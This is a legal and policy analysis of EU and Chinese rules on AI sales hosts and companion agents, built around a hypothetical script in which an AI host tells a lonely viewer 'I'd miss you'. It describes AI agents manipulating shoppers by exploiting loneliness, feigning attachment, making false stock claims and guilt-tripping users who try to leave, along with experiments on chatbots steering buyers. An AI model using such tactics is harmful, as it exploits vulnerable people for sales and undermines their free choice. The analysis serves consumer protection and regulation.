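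Some of the Chinese hardship accounts would fit the entry on livelihood well if they sold to Europeans. "Wang Jianguo", the AI father who asked older women to buy goods so that he could support his son, was appealing to his livelihood. The boy who said he was one order short in a sales contest was not clearly doing so, and an authority would probably have to treat his story as an ordinary lie.

### "I'd miss you" as undue influence

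Line 6 is not on the blacklist, so an authority would have to show that the seller held a position of power, used it to apply pressure, and significantly limited the viewer's ability to decide.

Power is the most doubtful of these. A landlord or creditor clearly has power over a tenant or debtor, while a livestream viewer owes the host nothing and can close the app. But the seller's software has processed her remark about living alone, and she can't see what it does with the remark. If she has come to depend on the host's company, the seller also controls her access to it. It is unclear whether this amounts to power in the legal sense.

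"I'd miss you" is mild pressure when the host says it once. The viewer still knows what the cream is and what it costs, and she could easily decide not to buy it. The woman who buys a hundred jars over six months is in a different position. A European authority could use the same conversation logs as the FTC, but to show that her ability to decide had been reduced. It would not have to weigh the benefits of friendly conversation against the harm.

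One of the factors for judging whether a practice is aggressive comes closer to applying. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 9(c) refers to a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Living alone is not in itself a misfortune. The case would be much stronger if a woman mentioned in the comments that her husband died last month. The seller might answer that nobody at the company read her comment, but that answer is weak if the company trained its host to pick up personal remarks because doing so raised orders.

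Authorities normally assess a practice from the perspective of the average consumer. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that when a practice targets particularly vulnerable people, authorities can assess it from their perspective instead. The UCPD describes these people by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", which does not cover a lonely woman of fifty with good health and ordinary scepticism.

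In Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice recognised that biases can affect even the average consumer, so a seller can't argue that a reasonably observant adult is by definition immune to a well-aimed appeal. But an authority would still have to show that the particular pitch, in its circumstances, was likely to impair the buyer's judgment.

### The AI Act and significant harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when significant harm is involved. The machine in line 6 uses a remark about living alone to make a sale, which seems to be the kind of conduct legislators had in mind, but the ban would not cover it without such harm.

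An authority could more easily prove a manipulative technique for the original line than for the rewritten version, in which the host says it is only software and offers company. The rewritten line might still exploit a vulnerability, if loneliness counts as one. With either version, an authority could not meet the harm requirement when the viewer pays $30 for a jar of cream that does what its label promises.

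The average losses in the fund and clothing experiments were even smaller, from a few pence to just over a euro. To use Article 5 against sales like these, an authority would have to argue that many small losses add up to a significant one.

Article 5 is more useful when a sale endangers someone's health or savings. A heart patient who trusts an AI-generated doctor and stops taking medicine has suffered significant harm, whatever the beads cost. The sale of the hundred jars might also count as significant harm.

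In a November 2025 briefing, the law firm Goodwin (2025) concluded that chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal duties under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. The labelling duties in Article 50 have since begun to apply, but they do not regulate the content of a sales pitch. Goodwin also noted that the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk but permits it.

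### What platforms must do

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms, including those that carry shopping streams, to design, organise or operate their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. This could cover a false countdown that the platform itself displays beside the host. Article 25 does not apply to the merchant, and it excludes practices that the UCPD or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers. Since the UCPD covers sales pitches, the DSA applies to very little of the knee-cream script.

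Other articles prohibit platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling minors or using especially sensitive personal data, and require them to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial. A platform can comply with these rules even if a properly declared host tells a lonely viewer that it would miss her.

In a policy brief for the DSA Observatory, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the scope and enforcement of the Digital Services Act are too weak to prevent harm from manipulative design. The cases that commentators cite concern apps and subscriptions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions an EU dispute over cancelling Amazon Prime and points to the Commission's current proceedings against Snapchat, which raise questions about design that keeps people using an app. There seems to be no EU decision yet about an AI seller's emotional appeal.

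### A proposal to replace the directive

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions and may change any of it. In 2025 Goodwin estimated that the act could enter into force by late 2027. Its rules would apply twelve months later, so on this estimate sellers would have to follow them from late 2028.

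The act would govern selling offline as well as online. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call its title a misnomer because it is a new general law on unfair commercial practices. The proposal keeps the substance of the UCPD, including the general clause, the rules on aggressive practices and the blacklist, so line 5 would stay banned. It also adds a chapter of nearly twenty new duties for digital markets, and breaking any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice.

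The UCPD is a directive, which each member state has written into its own law, while the new act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the main reason for the change is enforcement, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. For infringements widespread across the EU, Article 35(6) would let the Commission fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. This power depends on a companion reform of how authorities cooperate, and Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes the fines to that reform. The maximum fine from national authorities for such infringements would remain at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned.

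Article 5(3) would redefine vulnerable consumers to cover disability, age and credulity, as well as any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took that phrase from the existing rule on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable.

The new wording helps the knee-cream viewer only if her loneliness is grave. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), describes vulnerability online as situational. Exhaustion, money trouble, distress or loneliness can change how someone responds to pressure, and companies watch for these states and adapt. A person who is just tired and a bit lonely at midnight would have trouble showing that her condition is grave, although that may be exactly when a pitch works on her.

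### Does the ban on manipulative interfaces cover what an agent says?

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or is otherwise likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface and has no exclusion for practices that consumer law already covers.

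An annex would ban ten designs in all circumstances. Dolejš, in the Czech report *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, puts the whole blacklist at 62 entries, including these ten. Commentators' examples of the ten include false scarcity, pre-ticked extras, fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a consumer's decision. The drafters evidently had screens in mind, but an AI sales agent could produce a similar effect in conversation.

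| Blacklisted design | What an AI sales agent could do |
|---|---|
| False claims of low stock | Say "Only nine jars left" |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Sound hurt when the shopper declines |
| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Answer each "no" with a new reason to buy |
| Deliberately complicated refusal | Keep asking questions instead of processing a cancellation |
| Making the highlighted option seem the only one | Recommend one cream as if there were no others |
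| Pre-ticked extras | Add a second jar to the basket unless she objects |
| Fake notifications | Send a message that a friend is waiting, when it is a sales chat |

On a narrow reading, an interface is a screen's layout, including its buttons, boxes and menus, and anything inside the chat window is content. A court might prefer this reading for the ten banned designs, because the bans allow no defence based on circumstances and traders need to know exactly what they cover.

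The broader reading starts from the word "operate". In a chat window, the conversation is nearly the whole interface. The shopper asks, compares, objects and perhaps orders in the same conversation, and a seller that tunes the agent's replies is deciding how that conversation works. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* quotes an earlier definition of dark patterns from a Commission working paper, which covers practices deployed through the "structure, design or functionalities of digital interfaces or system architecture". An instruction for the agent to respond warmly to signs of loneliness fits "functionalities" better than "layout". The working paper is not the proposed law, but it suggests that officials were considering more than the design of buttons.

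Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital chapter, also supports the broader reading. Suppose a shop removed a pop-up that nagged customers who declined an offer and had its agent nag them in the chat instead. An authority could treat the switch as circumvention without deciding whether speech in general counts as an interface.

I think Article 10 would probably cover a chat agent in the seller's own shop. A livestream is a harder case because the platform operates the app while the merchant supplies the host. The merchant may organise the livestream room, but the host's talk is more like a broadcast than a control that viewers use. The case for covering a recorded advertisement is weaker still.

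Even where Article 10 applies, an authority would have to show that line 6 is likely to manipulate. The blacklist would be little help, since the host says the line before the viewer has refused anything. Tests by the seller showing that the line raises orders would not be enough to prove that it distorts economic behaviour, because discounts also raise orders and are not considered distortion. The authority would still need to explain why the increase came from impaired judgment and not from a good reason to buy.

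The proposal would be clearer for the "You're leaving already?" replies of companion apps. Article 3(3) confirms that continuing to use a service is a decision that consumer law protects, so an authority would not have to identify a purchase. An agent that tries to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is also arguably trying to reverse a decision the user has just made.

Article 10 would let the Commission extend the list of banned designs without a new law. For instance, it might ban agents that feign loneliness when a customer leaves. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, since manipulative practices also occur offline. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be arguments about whether new bans are too essential a matter for the Commission to decide alone.

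### Is an AI host an influencer?

Article 11 would regulate influencer marketing. Article 3(15) defines influencers as traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. An AI host can't be a trader, so the question is whether the business behind it meets the definition.

A merchant that runs its own AI host is not an influencer, because it is promoting its own goods and nobody pays it to do so. Most merchants' livestream rooms that sell through AI hosts work this way. Luo Yonghao probably would be an influencer if a brand paid him for a stream by his avatar, since his own popularity sells the goods.

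Fang Taozi, the AI actress who recommended contact lenses, falls between these cases. Her operator took a fee, and more than half a million people follow her account. But the definition concerns traders who use their own popularity, and the audience follows Fang. Few of her followers could name the operator. An authority could reasonably answer that the operator owns the account and sells access to its followers, so the popularity is commercially its own. Otherwise, any agency could avoid Article 11 by replacing human influencers with generated ones. The same reasoning would cover the Xiaohai accounts, which earned commission on what viewers bought.

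Classifying the operator as an influencer would have limited consequences. The operator would have to label each communication as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", using the platform's own declaration tool where the DSA applies. It could not urge minors to buy, or promote dangerous products or products that cannot legally be advertised. The brand would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the operator complied. None of these rules limits emotional appeals to adults, so a labelled Xiaohai could still express concern for his tired aunties.

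### Profiling and the ban that was left out

Article 12 covers advertisements targeted by profiling, which means using personal data to assess what someone is like. It would ban them when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, and when the targeting uses special categories of data under the GDPR, such as health data. These limits already bind online platforms, and the act would extend them to other traders.

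This leads to an odd result for the knee-cream viewer. Her sore knees are health information, so the seller might break Article 12 by choosing her for an advertisement because of them. Living alone is not a special category of data. If the host's use of her comment counts as profiling at all, Article 12 would protect her against an appeal based on her sore knees but not one based on her loneliness.

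According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain it. Of all the measures in the package, that ban would have come closest to line 6.

Article 13 would ban personalised prices, based on profiling, that are reasonably likely to harm someone the trader knows to be a minor or vulnerable. A seller that offers everyone the same jar at the same price would not break this rule, however it persuades them to buy. Both articles add that traders need not process more personal data to find out who is vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it also makes a seller who avoids finding out legally safer than one who checks. A chat agent complicates this, because customers often volunteer their troubles, and the logs would record what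 the seller's system had received.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it mentions autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. Adults would be able to switch such features off. For a shop's chat agent, that might mean a setting that stops it from starting conversations or remembering personal remarks, though a viewer who enjoys the host's company is unlikely to look for it.

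### Agents that buy for the consumer

Articles 26 and 27 concern AI that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. An AI host that talks while the viewer taps the purchase link does none of this, so Article 26 would not cover it. The law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the article would cover both a shop's assistant that can place the order itself and an independent agent that buys from many shops.

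When consumers first use such a system, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price above a limit. They could change this setting at any time. If the agent asks for confirmation, it must first give key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Dolejš cites lawyers who think the definition also covers simple rule-based tools, since it does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI.

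Article 26(4)(b) is the closest the proposal comes to a persuasion notice. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she chose to let it buy freely. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give sponsored suggestions as an example. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, told a trade publication that the disclosure duty should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

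The duty would have changed the eBook experiment only if the chatbot could have bought the books itself. Even then, it might have had little effect, because the warning and labels made no clear difference to what readers chose. Disclosure and a confirmation step at the moment of purchase might work better than a label at the start, but the experiment did not test that. It's also unclear what a shop's own assistant should disclose. It always works for the shop, and people would soon start tapping through a notice of this shown before every order.

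Article 27 would ease information duties where software acts on both sides of a sale. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not cover an agent that arranges a loan.

### Whether the EU needs a new law

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other large technology companies told the Commission in the public consultation that it did not need a new law because existing EU law already deals with these harms. A&L Goodbody similarly disputes the Commission's view that no current law directly addresses addictive design. Retailers have been less hostile since the proposal came out. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three trade associations ask legislators to focus on enforcement and real gaps without burdening businesses that already comply.

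Digital rights advocate Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees with the companies, granting that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design. She argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complicated assessment each time, which a list of banned designs would make unnecessary. The European consumer organisation BEUC backs the proposal for similar reasons in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* and expects it to provide clearer guardrails.

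The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an authority should have to prove. I think the advocates have the better argument on false stock claims and fake notifications. Nobody has a legitimate interest in a false stock claim, so assessing each case mostly wastes time. For emotional selling, an open standard such as undue influence may be the right tool, because some warm remarks are harmless or welcome and a list can't easily separate them from exploitation. The companies' position would be stronger if authorities had ever used that standard against a pitch like line 6.

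Some critics wanted the open standard itself to change. The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed that the general clause state explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches a trader's duty of diligence. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. Either change would have made line 6 easier to challenge. The Commission instead carried over the substance of the general clause.

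Others doubt the remedies. The Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred that consumers opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Commission's decision leaves people to protect themselves from techniques that companies design and test. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where annoying controls turned people against the law instead of the tracking. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, from the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, also warns that one of the rules could become the next cookie banner and notes that some of the limits would protect only minors.

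By contrast, the think tank CIPL (2026) argued before publication that rules based on vulnerability, such as age or health, would conflict with safeguards in the GDPR and the DSA. This is a problem for any rule that makes sellers identify vulnerable customers, because they would have to collect sensitive data to do it. The objection is weaker against the ban that the Commission left out, because a seller does not need to collect new data to avoid exploiting a weakness that a customer has mentioned.

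Parliament or the Council could still put that ban back. If they don't, member states will have little room to add it themselves, because the regulation would limit stricter national rules.

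## What Chinese law asks of AI hosts and human-like AI

China already has a rule close to the ban that the European Commission left out of its proposal. Under measures in force since 15 July 2026, an AI service that maintains an emotional relationship with its users may not manipulate their feelings to lead them into unreasonable decisions. But those measures do not cover most shops, and the rules for shopping streams, which do cover the knee-cream seller, contain no such ban.

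### Duties in a shopping stream

SAMR and the CAC released the livestream measures on 7 January 2026, and Zhang describes them as the first rules for the trade to cover AI hosts. Most of the 69 articles deal with identifying sellers and checking what they tell viewers.

| Party | Main duties | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Check each operator's identity at least every six months; monitor streams; act against false promotion made with AI | For most failures, an order to correct, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
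| Room operator | Check the actual seller and its licences; review the pitch, set and props before a stream; correct hosts' mistakes on air | The same for failed checks; heavier fines for false promotion |
| Host agency | Verify, train and supervise hosts; check the operators it works with; arrange no fake sales or reviews | The same for failed checks; heavier fines for fake sales or reviews |
| Marketing staff | Attend training; make no false or misleading claims | The employer is liable if the host was doing her job |

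Platforms must watch certain livestream rooms more closely, including those with many followers, large sales or repeated violations, and those selling goods that affect people's health. A popular room selling a cream for sore knees would probably need this closer monitoring. Platforms' sanctions range from a warning to closing the account and blacklisting the operator. They must also try to stop blacklisted operators from returning under new accounts.

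Sellers can't avoid these duties by leaving the big platforms. Many merchants have moved their streams into WeChat groups or their own apps, but 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that the definition of a room operator still applies there. A company that runs a room on a brand's behalf takes on the operator's duties, and cannot avoid them by claiming to be only a service provider.

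### Who is liable for an AI host

The cream company or the firm that runs its livestream room is the operator liable for the AI host selling the knee cream. False claims about the cream fall under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to 2 million yuan in serious cases, or under the Advertising Law if the pitch counts as advertising.

Some of the duties are written for human hosts. Operators must correct slips and improper statements by "marketing staff" on the spot, but that term covers only natural persons. Read literally, the duty doesn't cover AI hosts. The duty to review a pitch before the stream does, because it concerns the content of the pitch, whoever delivers it. An operator can review the first five lines of the knee-cream script in advance, but not line 6, which the host composes during the stream.

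李 and colleagues think the measures turn agencies from brokers into parties with their own legal duties to train hosts and check goods. Because an agency that manages only generated presenters has no hosts, it could likewise avoid the duties to verify and train them. It would still have an operator's duties if it ran the livestream room.

The livestream measures do not clearly cover line 6. Their ban on false promotion concerns the goods and the seller, and "I'd miss you" makes no claim about either. Article 3 requires everyone in the trade to deal voluntarily, fairly and in good faith, but the chapter on penalties sets no fine for violating it.

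### The measures on human-like AI

The CAC, SAMR and three other bodies published the second set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, on 10 April 2026. The measures apply to AI services, such as companion apps, that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication and offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction.

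Article 8 contains two bans that can apply without a false statement. Providers may not flatter users excessively or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation or similar means to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' lawful rights and interests, according to the complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

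Article 10 covers the design of the service and bars providers from making it a goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce addiction. Chen Zihan (2026) explains in the newspaper Legal Daily that rules on content aren't enough, because messages that are each lawful can together amount to emotional manipulation. Regulators therefore have to look at the product's design and aims. An AI host's friendly remarks over many evenings could amount to such manipulation.

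Article 19 requires a provider to stop when a user asks to leave and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. Companion apps that answer a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing" are prolonging the conversation in this way.

Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and need a parent's consent before offering any other human-like service to a child under 14. A special mode for minors must let guardians block particular characters and limit spending.

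The protections for older people are weaker. Providers must guide them in healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. A December 2025 draft would have banned services that simulate family relationships for elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final text contains no such ban. The Xiaohai accounts, whose AI character called older women "mums", depended on that kind of relationship, although their recorded videos might not have counted as interaction.

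### Does a sales agent fall inside?

The scope clause excludes "intelligent customer service", question-answering, work assistants, education and research, but only if the service involves no sustained emotional interaction. A shop's agent is therefore not automatically exempt.

In an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying (2026) finds that the definition requires imitation of a person, continuity and emotional interaction. Zhang Ying thinks the deciding question is whether the core service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship. On this reading, almost every AI sales agent falls outside the definition, because its core service is selling. Ottilie, the beauty host that made up a boyfriend for one viewer, told her an emotional story but was not maintaining a relationship with her.

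The drafting history also favours sellers. The December 2025 draft covered any emotional interaction by an AI that imitates a person. The final Article 2 added the word "sustained" and the exclusion for customer service.

But under the clause, a customer service agent loses its exemption if the interaction is emotional and sustained. The clause does not mention a core service. The knee-cream host has talked with the same viewer on several evenings and uses what she said about living alone. It also tells her, "I'm here every night," so the seller could hardly deny that the contact is sustained. The better reading is that the measures cover this host but not an agent that answers questions about sizes and delivery. A regulator might hesitate over a livestream, where the host is talking to a whole room, so the case would be clearer if the host said the same words in a private chat.

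An agent could also cross the boundary without anyone at the company deciding it should. Zhang Ying doubts that sorting AI by type of service will work, because general assistants such as ChatGPT can also make users emotionally dependent. A shopper might likewise ask a sales agent about a late parcel and a month later be telling it about her day.

Complying with the measures is burdensome. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the duties, which include a safety assessment before launch and an agreement that collects each user's age and an emergency contact. Few shops want to ask for an emergency contact before a sale. The least burdensome option for a seller is to stop its agent from forming attachments, which would also remove line 6. A seller based abroad may not have to comply, since Latham & Watkins think the measures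 probably don't extend to offshore providers.

### Applying the ban to "I'd miss you"

If the rules cover the host, an authority would have to show emotional manipulation, an unreasonable decision and harm to the viewer's lawful rights. It would not have to prove a position of power, which the EU's rule on undue influence requires, or significant harm, which the AI Act requires. The rewritten line, in which the host says it is software, would not be a defence.

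In an interview about companion robots that Xinhua republished, Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, described what manipulation might mean. Zhang argued that companies should not exploit a user's illness, age or similar objective disadvantage to induce unreasonable spending. Sore knees and old age fit this description more clearly than living alone, which a seller can exploit just as easily.

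The ban would probably not apply to one $30 jar of a cream that does what its label promises, because that is a reasonable purchase for somebody with sore knees. Buying a hundred jars in six months is not reasonable, and Article 13 might apply too. It requires a provider that finds a user suffering a major loss of property to step in to help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The seller would have to warn the woman's family about its own sales, which it is unlikely to do unless a regulator forces it.

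The fines are modest. If no other law provides a penalty, authorities can warn a provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The higher range, up to 200,000 yuan, applies only when the provider endangers people's life or health and harm results, so financial loss alone would not trigger it.

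### The draft on digital virtual humans

The CAC published a third set of rules in draft on 3 April 2026. The lawyer Huang Chunlin (2026) summarizes their definition of a digital virtual human as a virtual figure, controlled by a person or a computer, that imitates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. AI hosts plainly meet this definition, which does not require emotional interaction.

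GDN Online reports that the draft would require a prominent "digital human" label and bar virtual humans from offering "virtual intimate relationships" to anyone under 18. It would also prohibit using someone's personal information to create a virtual human without their consent, or using a virtual human to get past an identity check.

The larger change for sellers would be in who is responsible. Chen Bing (2026), a competition law scholar at Nankai University, explains that the draft divides duties among the technology supplier, the service provider, the business using the service and the platform that spreads the content. The service provider and the business using it would both have to review content and respond to emergencies, and whoever controls the figure would bear final responsibility. A company that rents out AI hosts and whose model writes their scripts would therefore have duties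 of its own under the draft.

The drafters seem to have meant the rules to overlap. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, read the measures on human-like AI as governing the interaction and the draft as governing the figure. A host that befriends viewers could fall under both, and under the livestream measures.

The draft has not become law. The consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. In August Chen Bing urged the government to adopt it soon, and 程 still called it a draft on 7 December.

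### Enforcement in 2026

Chinese authorities have punished platforms much more heavily than the businesses behind AI hosts. CMS's *China regulatory update* reports that SAMR took a total of 26.69 million yuan in fines and confiscated income from Kuaishou Shop, Kuaishou's retail arm. SAMR imposed the penalty in December 2025 and published the details on 30 January 2026, two days before the livestream measures took effect. None of the listed violations concerned AI hosts. They included illegal advertisements and helping sellers with false promotion, as well as unreasonable merchant fees and illegal wildlife sales, so it is unclear how much of the total was for promotion.

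In April, SAMR fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for food safety violations, and fined their legal representatives another 19.7 million. The platforms had failed to check the licences of shops on their apps. Platforms must now also check livestream operators, so these penalties suggest how large SAMR's fines could be if it considers such a failure serious.

The published cases against AI sellers are smaller. The operator of Fang Taozi, the AI actress who recommended contact lenses, paid 68,288 yuan. Platforms have dealt with far more accounts than regulators have, as in Douyin's autumn action against marketing accounts that abuse AI. They delete videos and close accounts but don't recover what buyers paid. There seems to be no published case yet under the ban on emotional manipulation, which has been in force for less than five months.

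Complaints suggest that the authorities have plenty to investigate. During this year's "618" shopping festival, the China Consumers Association counted about 1.92 million complaints in its monitoring of online discussion, of which 320,478 concerned improper marketing. 程 writes that the association's report named AI fakery and invented scenes as a new problem, but the 320,478 complaints cover improper marketing of all kinds.

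### Fines compared with earnings

An operator can start with very little money. 程 found AI host tools on shopping sites for about 250 yuan a year and sales-video apps for 60 to 100 yuan a month.

The income can be much larger. One brand offered the Xiaohai accounts a commission of 52 percent, or about 51 yuan on a 99-yuan order of perilla seed oil. At that rate, an account would need nearly 2,000 orders to cover a fine of 100,000 yuan. The accounts had sold from a few dozen to several thousand items each, so the maximum fine would take everything most of them had earned, if the authorities found the operator. But an operator with twenty accounts might lose only one, and for many breaches of the livestream measures the first step is an order to correct the breach.

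The Fang Taozi fine offset the operator's fee but did not affect the brand's sales. It came to less than 0.7 yuan for each of the more than 100,000 units sold. The avatar of Luo Yonghao, a top livestream host, took orders worth more than 55 million yuan in one stream, about twice the Kuaishou penalty, though the profit on those orders would be smaller.

The maximum fine under the measures on human-like AI is also low relative to potential sales. Five customers who each bought a hundred jars of knee cream would bring in about 100,000 yuan, as much as the fine. A seller would have more to fear from the power to shut down its agent.

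### Tracing the people behind an account

Throwaway accounts make operators hard to find. By the time regulators have followed one, 程 reports, the person who controlled it has often disappeared.

The livestream measures are meant to prevent this through regular identity checks and blacklists. If regulators cannot reach an operator at its registered address, the platform must ask the operator to update its details within five working days and penalize it if it doesn't. These steps help less when someone registers with another person's papers. Another limit is that they apply to livestream sellers, while Xiaohai sold mainly through recorded clips.

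Many of the purchases are too small for anyone to pursue. One woman in Wenzhou told 程 that her mother-in-law, who had rarely shopped online, kept receiving cleaning cloths, detergents and fruit peelers that cost less than ten yuan each. Many did not match the video. She had bought them because a presenter said they worked well.

A person in the industry told 程 that platforms fear keyword filters would block honest reviewers, and that they often wait for a published penalty before updating their review software and instructing their human moderators. The Fang Taozi case may therefore have mattered more as a signal to platforms than as a punishment. Inspectors can't treat the use of AI as a violation in itself, so someone still has to examine what each host claims.

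These problems have led to calls to pursue everyone who helps make and profit from a fake pitch. After a state television exposé in September, Wan Shanshan (2026), a journalist at the Hunan news site 华声在线, argued that taking videos down after a violation is too slow and that platforms should check content first. Gao Yandong, a researcher at the Zhejiang Institute of Public Policy, would divide the work by role and degree of control:

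- Merchants would review scripts, delete invented testimony and keep recordings.
- Platforms would check sellers when they add product links or gain permission to sell, and send high-risk content to human reviewers.
- Toolmakers would build warnings and script checks into their sales templates.

Others want investigators to be able to trace who made the figure, wrote the script, ran the account, paid for the traffic, sold the goods and took the profit.

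Checks at the product link look most useful because an operator can abandon an account in a minute, but the goods still have to come from a warehouse and the commission still has to reach somebody. Most of these checks look for false claims, though, so a script filter that deletes "personally tested" would leave "I'd miss you" in place. Zhang Li's proposal for companion robots is better suited to lines like "I'd miss you" because it would have companies assess and limit, before launch, any interaction design that could lead to dependence or heavy spending.

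### Too heavy or too loose

Some businesspeople welcome the livestream measures. Zhang reports that Wu Di, a partner at Unique Capital, thinks they match many brands' hope that sellers will compete on products again and rely less on online marketing.

Commentators disagree about the burden that the rules on human-like AI place on companies. Geopolitechs, writing about the draft, expected companies to find it extremely difficult to turn provisions such as the mode for minors into working safeguards. Chen Liang, dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, sees the burden as useful and told Xinhua that it would move companies away from chasing the most immersive and habit-forming products.

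In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the measures are too loose. They find the definitions imprecise, the position of the regulated companies unclear and the test for vulnerable groups too simple. They would define the service with a general clause and a list of examples, give direct and indirect providers different duties, and require a risk test in advance. They would also consider a person's mental state, not only age, when deciding who needs special protection.

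That last change would matter most for the knee-cream viewer. A lonely woman of fifty gets none of the special protection that the measures give minors and older people, though she may be easier to manipulate than a contented woman of eighty. The drawback, as with European rules based on vulnerability, is that the seller would have to collect more data about her. The CAC could take the smaller step of explaining whether "sustained" refers to one long conversation or to repeated visits by the same viewer. Sellers whose hosts greet the same people every night would then know whether the ban on emotional manipulation applies to them.

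## How harm from persuasion can be measured

Several of the legal tests, including those in American unfairness law and the EU's AI Act, require proof of harm. An authority can't prove harm just by showing that a sales pitch works, because an effective pitch may also lead people to products that suit them better.

Influence and harm need separate measurements. A sales agent influences a shopper if she would have chosen differently with a neutral seller, and it harms her if her choice also leaves her worse off than she would have been with that seller.

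### Detriment per shopper

One formula holds both parts:

detriment per shopper = (change in the probability of buying the promoted product) × (average loss to those whom the pitch moved)

A shopper's loss is the net value of what she would otherwise have bought minus the net value of what she did buy, where net value is what a product is worth to her minus its price. If she would have bought nothing, her loss is the price she paid minus what the product is worth to her.

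Suppose again that 100,000 viewers hear line 6 of the knee-cream script and one in ten buys a $30 jar only because of it. If a jar is worth $20 to those buyers, each loses $10, so the detriment is $1 per viewer and $100,000 in total. If a jar is worth $40 to them, each gains $10 and the detriment is negative, even if one dislikes the line.

The measured harm also depends on what counts as a neutral seller. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot's bad advice moved 29 in 100 investors compared with a neutral seller who stays silent, and 53 in 100 compared with one who gives good advice.

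That experiment is unusual because the loss from picking the wrong fund is known. It was less than ten pence, so the detriment was under three pence per investor compared with the silent baseline. If each unit of play money had been worth £100, an investor who deposited all 100 units would have lost about £200 by picking the wrong fund. The detriment would then have been about £59 per investor, if the chatbot had been equally persuasive at those stakes.

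### The eBook experiments

The persuasive chatbot led 38.8 more readers per 100 to choose sponsored books than the search page did, and 34.4 more than a chatbot that described every book neutrally, which is arguably the fairer comparison. Both numbers measure influence, not harm. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so the readers who switched may have lost nothing.

After the debriefing, the share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups. It also fell by 3.2 points among readers whose chatbot had been neutral, so the pitch itself may explain less than 2 points of what looks like harm. Some readers may have given up the book out of annoyance, because the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation.

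Even a clean drop of 5 points would not capture most kinds of loss, because readers could only choose between the book and one dollar. A reader whose valuation fell from $6 to $2 would still keep the book, while one whose valuation fell from $1.05 to $0.95 would give it up. About two-thirds of readers had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to regret. Readers also could not swap the sponsored book for the one they would otherwise have picked.

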